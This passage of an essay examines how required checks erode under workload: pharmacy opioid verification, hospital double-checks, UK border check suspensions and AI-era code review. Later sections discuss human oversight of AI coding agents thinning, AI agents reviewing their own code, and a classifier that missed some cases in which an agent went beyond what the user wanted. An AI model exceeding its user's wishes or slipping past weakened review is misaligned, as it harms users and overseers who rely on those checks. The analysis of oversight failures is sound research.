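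Some of those calls may have been unnecessary, such as when the pharmacist already knew the patient's history. Even so, the change looks like silent weakening, and management's approval alone didn't make it a declared relaxation. The alert still appeared on the screen, and CVS could still truthfully say it had a system for identifying dangerous opioid prescriptions.

The complaint also alleges problems that more time per prescription would not have fixed. CVS allegedly barred individual pharmacies from refusing all prescriptions from a doctor they distrusted, and gave pharmacists no way to warn colleagues at other branches, so a patient turned away at one branch could go to another.

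### The companies' replies and the settlements

In April 2025, CVS asked the court to dismiss most of the claims, arguing that the government had failed to show that doctors wrote the more than 9,500 prescriptions in question unlawfully (Gavin, 2025). The company had earlier complained that the authorities were holding pharmacists to vague and constantly changing standards.

In October 2026, CVS agreed to pay $315 million and introduce additional safeguards (Richer, 2026, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*). The company said it had trained its pharmacists properly and given them "best-in-class" programmes to help them make decisions.

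The government had brought a similar case against Walgreens in January 2025. It alleged that from August 2012 to March 2023 the company pressured pharmacists to fill prescriptions without taking time to confirm they were valid, according to Axios' *Walgreens to pay $300M in settlement over invalid opioid scripts* (2025). The Justice Department also accused Walgreens compliance officials of ignoring evidence of unlawful dispensing and withholding data about suspicious prescribers from the company's pharmacists.

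Walgreens settled three months later for at least $300 million, an amount based on its ability to pay, and the government moved to drop its complaint. The company said the agreement resolved all its opioid litigation with federal, state and local governments on terms favourable to its cash flow (Los Angeles Times, *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement*, 2025).

A complaint presents one side's case through its most damaging examples. CVS fills more than a billion prescriptions a year, and quotations from unhappy employees can't show how often its pharmacists skipped a check. State regulators provide some separate support. In 2024 CVS paid $1.25 million to resolve claims by Ohio's pharmacy board that 22 stores were critically understaffed. In 2020 Oklahoma's board fined the company over conditions at four pharmacies. At one of them, investigators reviewed 305 prescriptions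 and found 66 errors. That result is little evidence about the other 9,000 pharmacies, but it shows how many errors an inspection can find.

### Checks that staff record without doing them

According to the Justice Department's complaint against CVS, one district leader also admitted that pharmacists would tick a box in the software to say they had called a prescriber when they hadn't called and had no time to. An auditor who relied on those ticks would have wrongly concluded that pharmacists were making the required calls.

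In a separate case, CVS paid $18.2 million in November 2025 to settle allegations about claims to Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme. Between 2010 and 2021, CVS allegedly certified electronically that patients had the medical conditions required for payment, but failed to verify or document this for many claims (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2025).

Requiring physical evidence of a check makes the record harder to falsify, though not impossible. Many hospitals have nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and software checks that the two match. Koppel and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five hospitals by observing nurses, interviewing staff and analysing records of overridden alerts, and identified 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses attached copies of patients'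 barcodes to carts, scanners or doorframes so they could scan a code without going to the patient. Others scanned the drugs for several patients in advance and carried them round together.

The software would then record a correct match even if the nurse gave the drug to the wrong person, because it had compared the drug with a piece of paper. Hurry was only one of the reasons, and Koppel and colleagues listed 31 causes, including smudged barcodes, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, flat batteries and poor wireless connections. Nurses with sick patients waiting worked around equipment that didn't work, and a manager who saw only the scanning records might not learn that the equipment was broken.

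Hospitals also require a second person to check some drugs. If two people each miss one error in ten and work independently, together they will miss only one in a hundred. If the second person accepts the first one's answer, the pair still misses one in ten, even though the record has two signatures.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses did some form of complete double-check for about 94 percent of these, which would look excellent in a compliance report, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent of the required total, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by stating the dose before the second nurse worked it out.

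Where double-checking was compulsory, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between doses that got a complete double-check and those that got an incomplete one or none. Only 231 doses lacked a complete double-check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

Pharmacists surveyed in Nebraska for *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* said errors and near misses were routine even with double-checks, and blamed most of them on workloads that made them rush. One wrote that staff still caught errors every day, but none had reached a patient in the past six months because the workload had become manageable.

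Nurses in the children's hospital chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses that the rules allowed them to check alone, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help with a particular dose gets a more attentive second look than one who needs a signature. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

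## How suspended checks became routine at the UK border

Between 2007 and 2011, managers at the UK border who faced long queues suspended whole checks, often for hours, for every passenger in a given category. *An investigation into border security checks* (Vine, 2012) reconstructs how this happened. John Vine was the independent inspector of the UK Border Agency, the part of the Home Office that ran passport control. His team examined logs and emails and interviewed 349 staff at ports.

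### Two checks and an exception

The older check used the Warnings Index, a watchlist of people wanted by the police, previously removed from Britain, or of interest to the authorities for other reasons. Until June 2007, officers looked up all passengers from outside the European Economic Area (EEA, meaning the EU and a few neighbours) but only some British and other EEA passengers. A new policy then required them to look up everyone. Officers also had to read the chip in newer passports, which holds a second copy of the photograph, to spot a tampered page.

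The policy allowed a manager, normally of inspector rank, to suspend the watchlist check if congestion put passengers' health and safety at risk. Managers first had to try to control the flow of people with the port operator or the emergency services. If that failed, they could suspend the check only for EEA and Swiss passengers on services that the agency considered low-risk. Officers still had to examine every passport, and managers had to record the suspension. This policy comes close to a declared relaxation. A 2007 briefing to the immigration minister included a promise that the agency would monitor suspensions and keep them to a minimum, but the agency never set up regular reports to senior managers.

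The fingerprint check, known as Secure ID, came later. People who need a visa give their fingerprints when they apply abroad. From the winter of 2009–10, officers at 31 UK locations scanned these passengers' fingers to confirm that the person carrying the visa had applied for it. The equipment at the ports cost about £5.9 million, but nobody wrote a policy on when staff could suspend its use. The project team recommended one in July 2010, but the agency disbanded the team soon afterwards and no one took up the work.

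### What staff left out, and how often

| What staff left out | Period | Recorded extent |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist check, mainly on EEA passengers | July 2007 to October 2011 | 354 suspensions, including 89 at Calais and 68 in Paris |
| Watchlist check on EEA passengers on Eurostar trains from French resorts | 2007 to 2011 | about 500,000 passengers |
| Fingerprint check on visa holders | June 2010 to November 2011 | 482 suspensions, 463 of them at Heathrow |
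| Reading of passport chips | January to June 2011 | 14,812 deactivations at ten ports |

These figures, all from Vine, can't be added up because they measure different things. At Calais, a suspension of the watchlist check could last 10 minutes or six and a half hours. Most of the fingerprint suspensions with recorded times lasted between one and four hours. The agency's data listed a single suspension for each of three Eurostar routes, although each of these suspensions had run for years. Trains on these routes came from Disneyland Paris, Avignon and a ski resort, where there were no British passport desks. Officers routinely looked up only passengers from outside the EEA. The agency's instructions allowed this, but Vine found no evidence that ministers knew.

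Queues may explain only some of the chip deactivations. The agency had not monitored the deactivations, and it suggested that officers might have switched the function off by accident, during training, or during technical faults.

The trend is clearest at Calais, which recorded no watchlist suspensions in 2007 or 2008, then 6 in 2009, 33 in 2010 and 50 in the first nine months of 2011. Britain checks passengers there before they board, and staff told Vine that traffic regularly backed up onto a motorway, where people left their cars to use roadside toilets. He found this explanation reasonable but could not confirm that managers had tried everything else first. The port's own log for 2011 listed 64 suspensions, and only 2 entries noted that staff had consulted the port operator or the emergency services.

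Exemptions also spread to people they were not meant for. In 2008 the immigration minister agreed that officers at the Channel ports in France did not have to look up children under 16 on school coaches. Vine found that staff had also waived the check for elderly passengers, scout groups and sports teams.

### Heathrow and the fingerprint check

Managers at Heathrow's Terminal 3 asked for permission to suspend the fingerprint check before they had the equipment. In February 2010 a senior official refused, writing that switching it off because of queues would be "indefensible on border security grounds". But in June a Heathrow manager allowed suspensions until a review was complete. The next month another email told staff that suspension "shouldn't be seen as a last resort" and that it was better to act before the hall got busy.

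Staff gave queues as the reason for 234 of Heathrow's 463 suspensions and a shortage of officers for 75. They mentioned health and safety in only 44 cases and gave no reason in 109.

Early in 2011 officials proposed making the fingerprint check discretionary. The immigration minister agreed, although he later said his approval was provisional. On 19 May the Home Secretary, Theresa May, excluded the fingerprint check from the plan. Vine treats every later suspension of the check as unauthorised, and he counted 106 at Heathrow by 1 November.

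By his figures, Heathrow recorded 357 suspensions in roughly the 11 months before the meeting on 19 May, or seven to eight a week, and about 93 in the ten weeks after it, or nine a week. The number dropped only at the end of July, when managers told staff to stop. Heathrow recorded 13 suspensions in the next 14 weeks. The true number was higher, because some officers wrongly believed that a new pilot scheme let them skip the fingerprint check, and they did not log this separately.

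Bastow interprets the drop as a sign that managers were trying to comply. That seems fair for the period after July, but not for the ten weeks before it. Theresa May had turned down a proposal, and Vine found no evidence that anyone told her Heathrow was already doing what she had refused to allow.

### How a temporary pilot became a daily habit

May approved the pilot on 22 July 2011. At busy times, officers could stop routinely reading the chips in EEA passports and stop looking up EEA children travelling with their families or on school trips. This was a declared and fairly modest relaxation of checks. The pilot had an end date, managers had to log each use, and officials promised ministers weekly reports.

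The permission was vague. May's office wrote that staff should relax the checks only when queues got "beyond a reasonable length", and nobody defined how long that was. Heathrow's director told all four terminals to use the pilot at least from 6 to 9 every morning and evening. Senior officials objected to the fixed hours, and three terminals gave them up. At Terminal 3, though, Vine's inspectors saw staff relaxing checks every morning from 6 to 9 even when the queues were reasonable. In another region, managers told staff to "use it or lose it". At the ports Vine inspected, staff used the pilot 2,081 times in 14 weeks.

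Heathrow managers also told officers not to question visa holders during the pilot unless something raised concern, and warned that ignoring this could affect their appraisals. Vine describes an officer who ignored the instructions and further questioned a passenger who had a valid visa and seemed genuine. The officer became suspicious, and the passenger turned out to have swallowed 93 packages of cocaine.

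One case doesn't show how many smugglers got through, but Heathrow's totals are suggestive. From August to October 2011, officers there refused entry to 1,610 people, 21 percent fewer than in the same months of 2010, even though the airport was busier. They detected slightly more forged documents, 106 compared with 96. Vine thought the pilot might have contributed to the drop in refusals but could not rule out other causes. In September, officials asked ministers to extend the pilot and wrote that they had found no disadvantages. They did not mention that refusals had already been down by a fifth in August.

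### Why nobody in charge noticed

Staff recorded most of the suspensions, but in ways that made the records hard to use, and their superiors rarely asked for them.

Each Heathrow terminal kept its own kind of log. Terminal 4 used a lined notebook that also contained complaints and other incidents. For 73 of its 245 suspensions, staff did not note when the fingerprint check resumed, so nobody could work out how many passengers had skipped it.

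Headquarters collected figures on watchlist suspensions from the ports only after the affair had begun. It reported 430 suspensions to Vine, but 76 of the entries were duplicates. It listed 50 suspensions at Calais in 2011, while the port's own log had 64. Only 6 of the 50 matched the local records in length. On 2 July, Calais logged a suspension of four and a half hours, which headquarters listed as 25 minutes.

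Staff at Birmingham gave "Excessive queues" as the reason for five suspensions. Headquarters' records listed the same five as "Excessive queues leading to health and safety concerns", the ground the policy allowed. Somebody may only have been making the wording consistent, but a manager who relied on the central list would have believed that all of Birmingham's suspensions followed the rules.

Ports did not have to report fingerprint suspensions to senior managers. The agency's board received a hint of them in December 2010, in one bullet point on a slide about border risks, but the minutes of the meeting do not mention it. During the pilot, ministers received only the first three of seven weekly reports, so they did not see the sixth, which mentioned five suspensions of the fingerprint check.

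Vine came across the problem while inspecting Terminal 3 in September and October 2011. He mentioned it to Brodie Clark, who headed the Border Force, the part of the agency that staffed the ports. On 11 October, Clark wrote to a colleague that he had told Vine such suspensions were "rare". The memo appears in *UK Border Controls* (2012), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office.

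The agency's new chief executive, Rob Whiteman, asked Clark for figures the next day. Clark replied that Heathrow had suspended the check 156 times in the past year, which was less than 1.8 percent of the "total checking effort". The logs Vine later examined imply about twice that rate over the whole period. If the percentage was a share of time, it also understated the share of passengers who went unchecked, because managers suspended the check when the halls were fullest. Bastow puts the average at about 100 minutes a day.

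Whiteman had started asking about the suspensions and might have discovered their extent without an outside inspector. But nobody senior had asked in the previous 16 months, and Vine concluded that proper oversight by senior managers would have revealed everything he found.

### Clark's defence

Clark told the Home Affairs Committee that he had approved fingerprint suspensions "to preserve the safety of the UK, not to weaken it". If a hall became dangerously full, managers might have to suspend the watchlist check, the main protection against terrorists. The fingerprint check was one of nine on visa holders and, in his view, among the least important. Staff could drop it first and keep the watchlist check. He also told Vine that no policy or minister had ever made the fingerprint check compulsory, although he had told his regional directors to treat it as mandatory.

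It is doubtful that a check had to be dropped each time, since few log entries mention health and safety. The exception in the 2007 policy also did not cover visa holders. If a check does have to be dropped, it makes sense to choose the least valuable one, but ministers valued the fingerprint check more highly than Clark did. Whiteman told the MPs that it caught few people, but that those it did catch could be serious cases and it also deterred others. Clark admitted that he had not raised the suspensions with any minister.

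Vine partly agreed with him about the lack of a policy, concluding that nobody could say with certainty whether the suspensions before 19 May 2011 were authorised. Bastow also objects to the portrayal of Clark as a "rogue civil servant", because the whole agency had come to depend on suspensions to cope with busy periods.

Vine warned against exaggerating the danger. Officers nearly always looked passengers up on the watchlist, even when managers had relaxed other checks. They still examined passports and, in most cases, read the chips. A wanted person travelling under their own name would therefore have had little chance of getting through, but someone using another person's visa would have had a better chance. The agency had never assessed how much the fingerprint check mattered, so Vine could not quantify the risk. Some officers pointed out to him that the busiest hours were often when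 flights with a high immigration risk arrived.

### How a shortcut becomes the standard

When a manager suspends a check, the queue should start moving faster within minutes, but any misses may never be discovered. In June 2010 Clark said the fingerprint check had produced about seven hits since its introduction, or roughly one a month across 31 locations, though a later count was higher. At that rate, suspending the check for two hours at one terminal would usually let through nobody who should have been stopped. Managers could suspend the check hundreds of times, see no harm and conclude that suspending it was safe.

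They may even have overestimated how much suspending the fingerprint check would shorten queues. A review in July 2010 found no clear evidence that the check lengthened them, though it noted that staff experience suggested otherwise.

This kind of one-sided feedback helps the lower standard of busy periods become routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). US space shuttle engineers repeatedly found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they became more confident that they could accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this growing acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved mostly followed their organisation's procedures and did not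 think they were being reckless.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones, so they push the work towards the boundary of safe operation without being able to see exactly where it is. Rasmussen thought that systems with several layers of protection were especially prone to this, because removing one layer usually has no visible effect. Clark's argument about nine checks illustrates the danger, since each check can look dispensable while the other eight are working, and a manager who drops one may not know what colleagues have dropped elsewhere.

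Unlike either account, Oliva and Sterman's 2001 model of eroding service standards gives a rate of decline. They fitted the model to data from a UK bank's lending centre. In the model, staff who hurry through a backlog come to regard the shorter time per order as normal. This standard falls more readily than it rises, so a temporary shortage of staff can lower it permanently.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this might work in a verification step. The written standard is 120 seconds per item, but reviewers spend only 90 during every peak. After each peak, the time they consider normal moves a fifth of the way from its current level towards 90 seconds.

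| Peaks so far | Time reviewers consider normal | Items per hour at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 seconds | 30 |
| 1 | 114 seconds | 32 |
| 2 | 109 seconds | 33 |
| 3 | 105 seconds | 34 |
| 4 | 102 seconds | 35 |
| 5 | 100 seconds | 36 |

No change is larger than 6 seconds, and nobody has decided to lower the standard. A manager would see each reviewer handling a fifth more items in ordinary hours and might conclude that five reviewers could do the work of six. Acting on that conclusion would make the next peak worse, much as CVS's staffing formula allegedly did in its pharmacies.

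The result depends heavily on two assumptions. In the table, the standard cannot fall below 90 seconds, because reviewers spend that long at every peak. If they instead spent a quarter less time than they then considered normal, there would be no such floor, and the standard would fall to 93 seconds after five peaks and 72 after ten.

The table also assumes that nothing raises the standard again between peaks. If reviewers returned to the full 120 seconds in each quiet period, and this moved their idea of normal a fifth of the way back to 120, the standard would settle between 103 and 107 seconds. Quiet periods are a good time to look for drift, because a reviewer who rushes when nobody is waiting has probably adopted the faster pace as normal.

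### Drift, overload or slack?

The border evidence only partly fits this theory. At Terminal 3, staff kept relaxing checks when queues were not unreasonable, which looks like drift. At Luton airport, the rank needed to authorise a fingerprint suspension also fell. A regional director approved one in early July 2010, an assistant director approved another a few days later, and by November 2011 an inspector could do so.

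The rise in suspensions at Calais is harder to interpret. Managers there may have become readier to suspend the watchlist check, or they may have applied the same standard while traffic grew or staff numbers fell. Vine told the agency to find out which. It would need to know how long the queues were when managers suspended the check and when they didn't. If managers suspended it when queues were shorter in 2011 than in 2009, that would be evidence that they had become readier to do so.

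Heathrow's fingerprint check is a poor example of drift in one respect, because it never had a settled standard to drift from. Managers wanted exemptions from the start. Of the 16 other ports with the equipment that Vine visited or telephoned, only Luton and Gatwick's South Terminal had suspended the check for non-technical reasons. Gatwick's regional director had told her staff that the check was compulsory, and they suspended it only after the pilot had confused them. But Heathrow was under far more strain, since about 58 percent of its passengers came from outside the EEA, compared with about 10 percent at Gatwick.

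Some shortcuts may do little harm. After visiting Calais, Clark thought looking up the children of British families coming home from holiday was a waste of time, and he was probably right that few of them were on a terrorist watchlist. Some travel companies argued that looking passengers up on arrival duplicated work, because the companies had already sent passengers' details to the authorities. If a check really does repeat an earlier one, little is lost by dropping it.

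An organisation can test what lighter checks miss by still giving a random sample of items the full check. When the Border Force tried lighter checks on EEA children in families again in late 2012, it kept full checks for a random 10 percent of them (Vine, 2012, *A Short-Notice Inspection of Birmingham Airport*). If the sample produces matches, officers are probably missing about nine times as many among the other children.

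Finding no matches in a sample does not show that there are none among the people who got a lighter check. Suppose that officers fully checked 3,000 children and found none on the watchlist. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, so the 27,000 children who got the lighter check could include about 27 matches. When real cases are this rare, it can help to plant test cases among the real ones, especially in both busy and quiet periods. If reviewers catch as many at the faster pace, they probably did not need the time they saved.

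### After the full checks returned

In November 2011 Whiteman ended the pilot and ordered full watchlist and fingerprint checks on everyone they applied to. Ports had to report to his office every six hours, and any exception needed his personal approval. By the end of January 2012 no port had asked to suspend either check on health and safety grounds. In *Home Secretary's statement on border security*, May (2012) accepted all of Vine's recommendations, including those on better records. She also separated the Border Force from the agency and promised a written list of compulsory checks, which was published that July.

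The queues then became a public embarrassment. In April 2012 some passengers at Heathrow waited two to three hours, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *The work of the Border Force* (2012). Staff numbers had fallen from 7,790 to 7,333 in a year, and the MPs worried that nobody had based those cuts on full checks for everyone. The suspensions had helped to conceal a lack of capacity. Once the waits were visible, the prime minister intervened, and the Home Office sent mobile teams to Heathrow and brought forward the recruitment of 70 officers. (European border authorities faced a similar choice in 2026. Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, reports that they switched off the EU's new biometric entry system when passengers overwhelmed it, and by September airports could no longer officially pause it, according to Pasola, in *Entry/Exit System update*.)

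The Border Force and Heathrow's owner disagreed about how long the queues were. The Border Force timed one passenger an hour and reported that 96 percent of non-EEA passengers at Heathrow got through within its 45-minute target in the first half of April. The airport's owner measured every 15 minutes and found that every terminal missed the target that month. At Terminal 5, only about 76 percent of non-EEA passengers got through in time.

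Some of the pressure may have moved to other checks. Unions told the Home Affairs Committee that managers were taking staff off customs work, such as searching for drugs, to deal with passport queues. The Border Force could not give the MPs comparable figures for Easter 2011 and Easter 2012 to settle the matter. Annual drug seizures roughly halved between 2008–09 and 2009–10, from 7,680 to 3,948, but that was well before full passport checks returned.

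The evidence from the pilot itself is firmer. The pilot's written instructions, which the Home Affairs Committee published, told staff to stop customs checks "based upon general profiling" while the lighter passport checks were in force. Unions also alleged that staff loosened the face matching at the automatic passport gates so that the gates would send fewer people to an officer. The immigration minister replied that staff could only make the matching stricter, but the MPs noted that Vine had raised the same issue after inspecting Terminal 3.

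Vine went back to Birmingham in November 2012. His inspectors watched officers deal with 450 passengers and carry out every required check, though the Border Force had two weeks' notice of the visit. Staff said they no longer expected to drop checks at busy times. Exceptions had also become more formal. When a power cut in March led staff to suspend checks without approval, one of them faced disciplinary action. When it happened again the next day, managers obtained approval from the head of the Border Force and sent a report to the Home Secretary. The MPs heard that delays that day were so long that 25 passengers crossed the border without waiting for a check.

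The inspectors also found that officers at Birmingham had processed 278 passengers with chip reading switched off since November 2011. At least 68 percent of these cases were handled by temporary staff, who had been brought in to keep queues down during the London Olympics and had not been trained on that function. Border Force managers had not noticed the problem before the inspection. That December, the Border Force changed the software so that staff could no longer switch off chip reading by accident.

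## When AI output outruns the people who review it

A software team can multiply the code it has to check by adopting an AI tool, whereas an airport gets more bags to screen only when more people fly. Code review also has the best data of any AI-related verification step, because software teams log the time of every submission, comment and approval. A programmer submits each change as a "pull request", which a colleague either sends back for revision or approves to be merged into the codebase.

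*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies suggesting that people should review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational software company, where the median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week. At 200 lines an hour, that respondent could review 1,200 to 2,000 lines a week, so a single 1,000-line change would take at least half of their reviewing time.

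### Slower reviews and more objections

The largest study suggests that reviewers have mostly slowed down. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, so the economists could compare each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted them. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the agents.

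Their November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the results.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Total time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
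| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |

Chen and Stratton found that reviewers took longer and commented more, whereas reviewers who were rubber-stamping would approve changes quickly and say little. A larger share of changes also needed revision, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written earlier that week that most teams cope with the extra code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

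Longer reviews don't necessarily mean closer reading, though. The "active review" figure presumably includes time the code's author spent on corrections. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43.4 percent more labour into review. If that estimate can be combined with the others, labour per pull request rose by about 6 percent and labour per line hardly changed. That would mean reviewers were about as careful as before, and most of the extra time went on waiting and revisions.

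Woodruff adds that firms that pay to have their engineering measured may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. Some of the extra comments may also come from AI review tools, which 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted, though people still did most of the reviewing.

In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and 341.4 percent if review speeds up as much as coding, a gap that indicates how strong the throughput pressure could become. Woodruff expects company boards to ask why review is so slow. He points out that approval times on a dashboard would fall whether a company adopted better tools or approved more changes automatically.

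### Signs of thinner review

Other evidence suggests that reviewers are less careful with large changes. At Salesforce, code volume rose by about 30 percent and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati report that the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, which they took as a sign that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with those changes.

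Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) found the same pattern in 261 code repositories. Changes of more than 1,000 lines got about a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones. Reviewers gave 62 percent of approvals without comment, and in the same repositories that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since early 2022. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on code changes, so it has an interest in finding reviewers inattentive. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but 509 approvals came too quickly for anyone to have read the change.

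In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47 percent of respondents said that since AI-assisted coding began they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19 percent said they did so less often. Forty-two percent felt more pressure to review faster, and 13 percent felt less. One developer said of colleagues submitting code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9 percent of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

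The most alarming figures come from the *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) by Faros AI, another vendor of engineering analytics. The report draws on data from 22,000 developers and says that 31 percent more pull requests merged without any review. That appears to be a rise in their number, not in their share of all pull requests. Completed tasks rose by 34 percent in the same data, so if pull requests rose about as much, the unreviewed share stayed roughly the same. Still, more unreviewed code would have entered the codebase.

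Faros also reports a fivefold rise in median review time, which fits Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews take longer. But its figures on quality are much worse than theirs. Bugs per developer rose by 54 percent, and incidents per pull request more than tripled.

At Meta, the clearest sign of overload is a backlog of code changes awaiting review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change grew by 105.9 percent in a year, measured in significant lines of code, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. The backlog gives reviewers a reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that they are hurrying, since a late review can still be thorough.

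### How both findings can be true

Suppose a team used to review 100 changes a week, each 100 lines long, and spent 30 minutes on each, a rate of 200 lines an hour. With AI tools, it gets 136 changes a week. Reviewers now spend 40 minutes on each of 116 changes of 100 lines, and an hour on each of 20 changes of 1,000 lines. The average review time per change has risen by 43 percent, but the team reviews 63 percent of the code at 1,000 lines an hour, five times the old rate.

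Changes that merge without review have no review time, so they don't count towards the average. A team can therefore review most changes more slowly while letting more code through unread.

Researchers could tell whether this is happening by measuring how much time reviewers actively spend per line, separately for small and large changes. They would also need the share of changes merged without review, excluding trivial automatic updates. To find out whether quality suffers, they could trace later bugs to the changes that caused them and compare how much review those changes had received.

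### Handing the review to AI

Many organisations now use AI to check code as well as write it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. In it, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written, but only 14 percent said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

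AI review has not clearly made it easier for reviewers to keep up. Newman and colleagues, three of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers and collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it. Most thought it had made their reviews better (78 percent) and faster (68 percent). But AI comments also create work. Of the respondents who described how they handled these comments, 89 percent said they checked whether the comments were valid.

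A throughput target can speed up the handover from human to AI review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had committed to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. According to Newman and colleagues' summary, review load rose equally, and AI review then largely replaced human review. The target counted changes that passed review, much as CVS's bonuses allegedly counted filled prescriptions.

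Meta hands code review over to AI only for changes that meet written criteria. Its system, RADAR, scores each change for the risk of causing a production incident, such as an outage. Low-risk changes go to an AI reviewer, which can accept one only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no warning sign, and then to automated checks. For code written by people, the default risk limit admits only the safest 5 percent of changes, while some automated tasks with a good safety record have a limit of 50 percent. RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes.

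This has much in common with a declared relaxation, because Meta set the limits in advance, can pause the system after an incident and has published the results. But RADAR has no end date, and Meta has already loosened one risk limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50.

Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of this gap may exist because RADAR selects safe changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth the rate of the flagged ones, whoever reviewed them. Meta could test the AI reviewer more fairly by sending a random sample of eligible changes to people, as the Border Force did with children.

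AI developers face the same problem with their own code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An engineer who spent five hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 40 hours a week to review eight times as much at the same pace. According to Boris Cherny, as reported by Fortune (2026), code review became the new constraint at Anthropic once Claude had sped up the writing. The company, which also uses Claude to help evaluate Claude, responded by having a team of Claude instances review code.

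### Permission prompts

Of the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63 percent said they required approval or warnings before AI agents took risky actions.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Careful reviewers could also approve that many, because most of the proposed actions may have been harmless. If 2 actions in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent. Someone who refused 7 percent of prompts at random would match the reported rate and still let through 93 percent of the harmful actions. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people review unless somebody also measures which actions they refuse.

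Anthropic responded mainly by asking users for approval less often. In October 2025 it introduced a sandbox that confines the agent to chosen files and network addresses, and said this had cut prompts by 84 percent in its own use. In 2026 it added an "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides which actions to block. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. We can't tell whether that is better or worse than human approval without knowing how often users miss such cases themselves.

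Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted it more often while it was working. They may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the work, which is reasonable if they can stop or undo a mistake in time, but much less useful when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

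### Insurance claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a US health insurer, that flagged claims for treatments not on the company's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor said that doctors approved the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

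Cigna said the system was a simple matching tool, not AI, and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said nobody was denied care, because patients had already received the treatment. The case is therefore better evidence about people signing off on automated recommendations than about AI.

The doctors were reviewing proposed denials, so when they missed an error, they signed a wrongful denial. People wrongly stopped at a border can complain on the spot, but a patient whose claim is wrongly denied has to appeal, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to do so. Denials also save an insurer money. Hurried reviewers may therefore approve too much in one job and refuse too much in another, depending on which mistakes bring complaints or costs.

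Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had reviewed the insurance claims or whether any particular denial was wrong.

### How far the comparison with airports, pharmacies and borders holds

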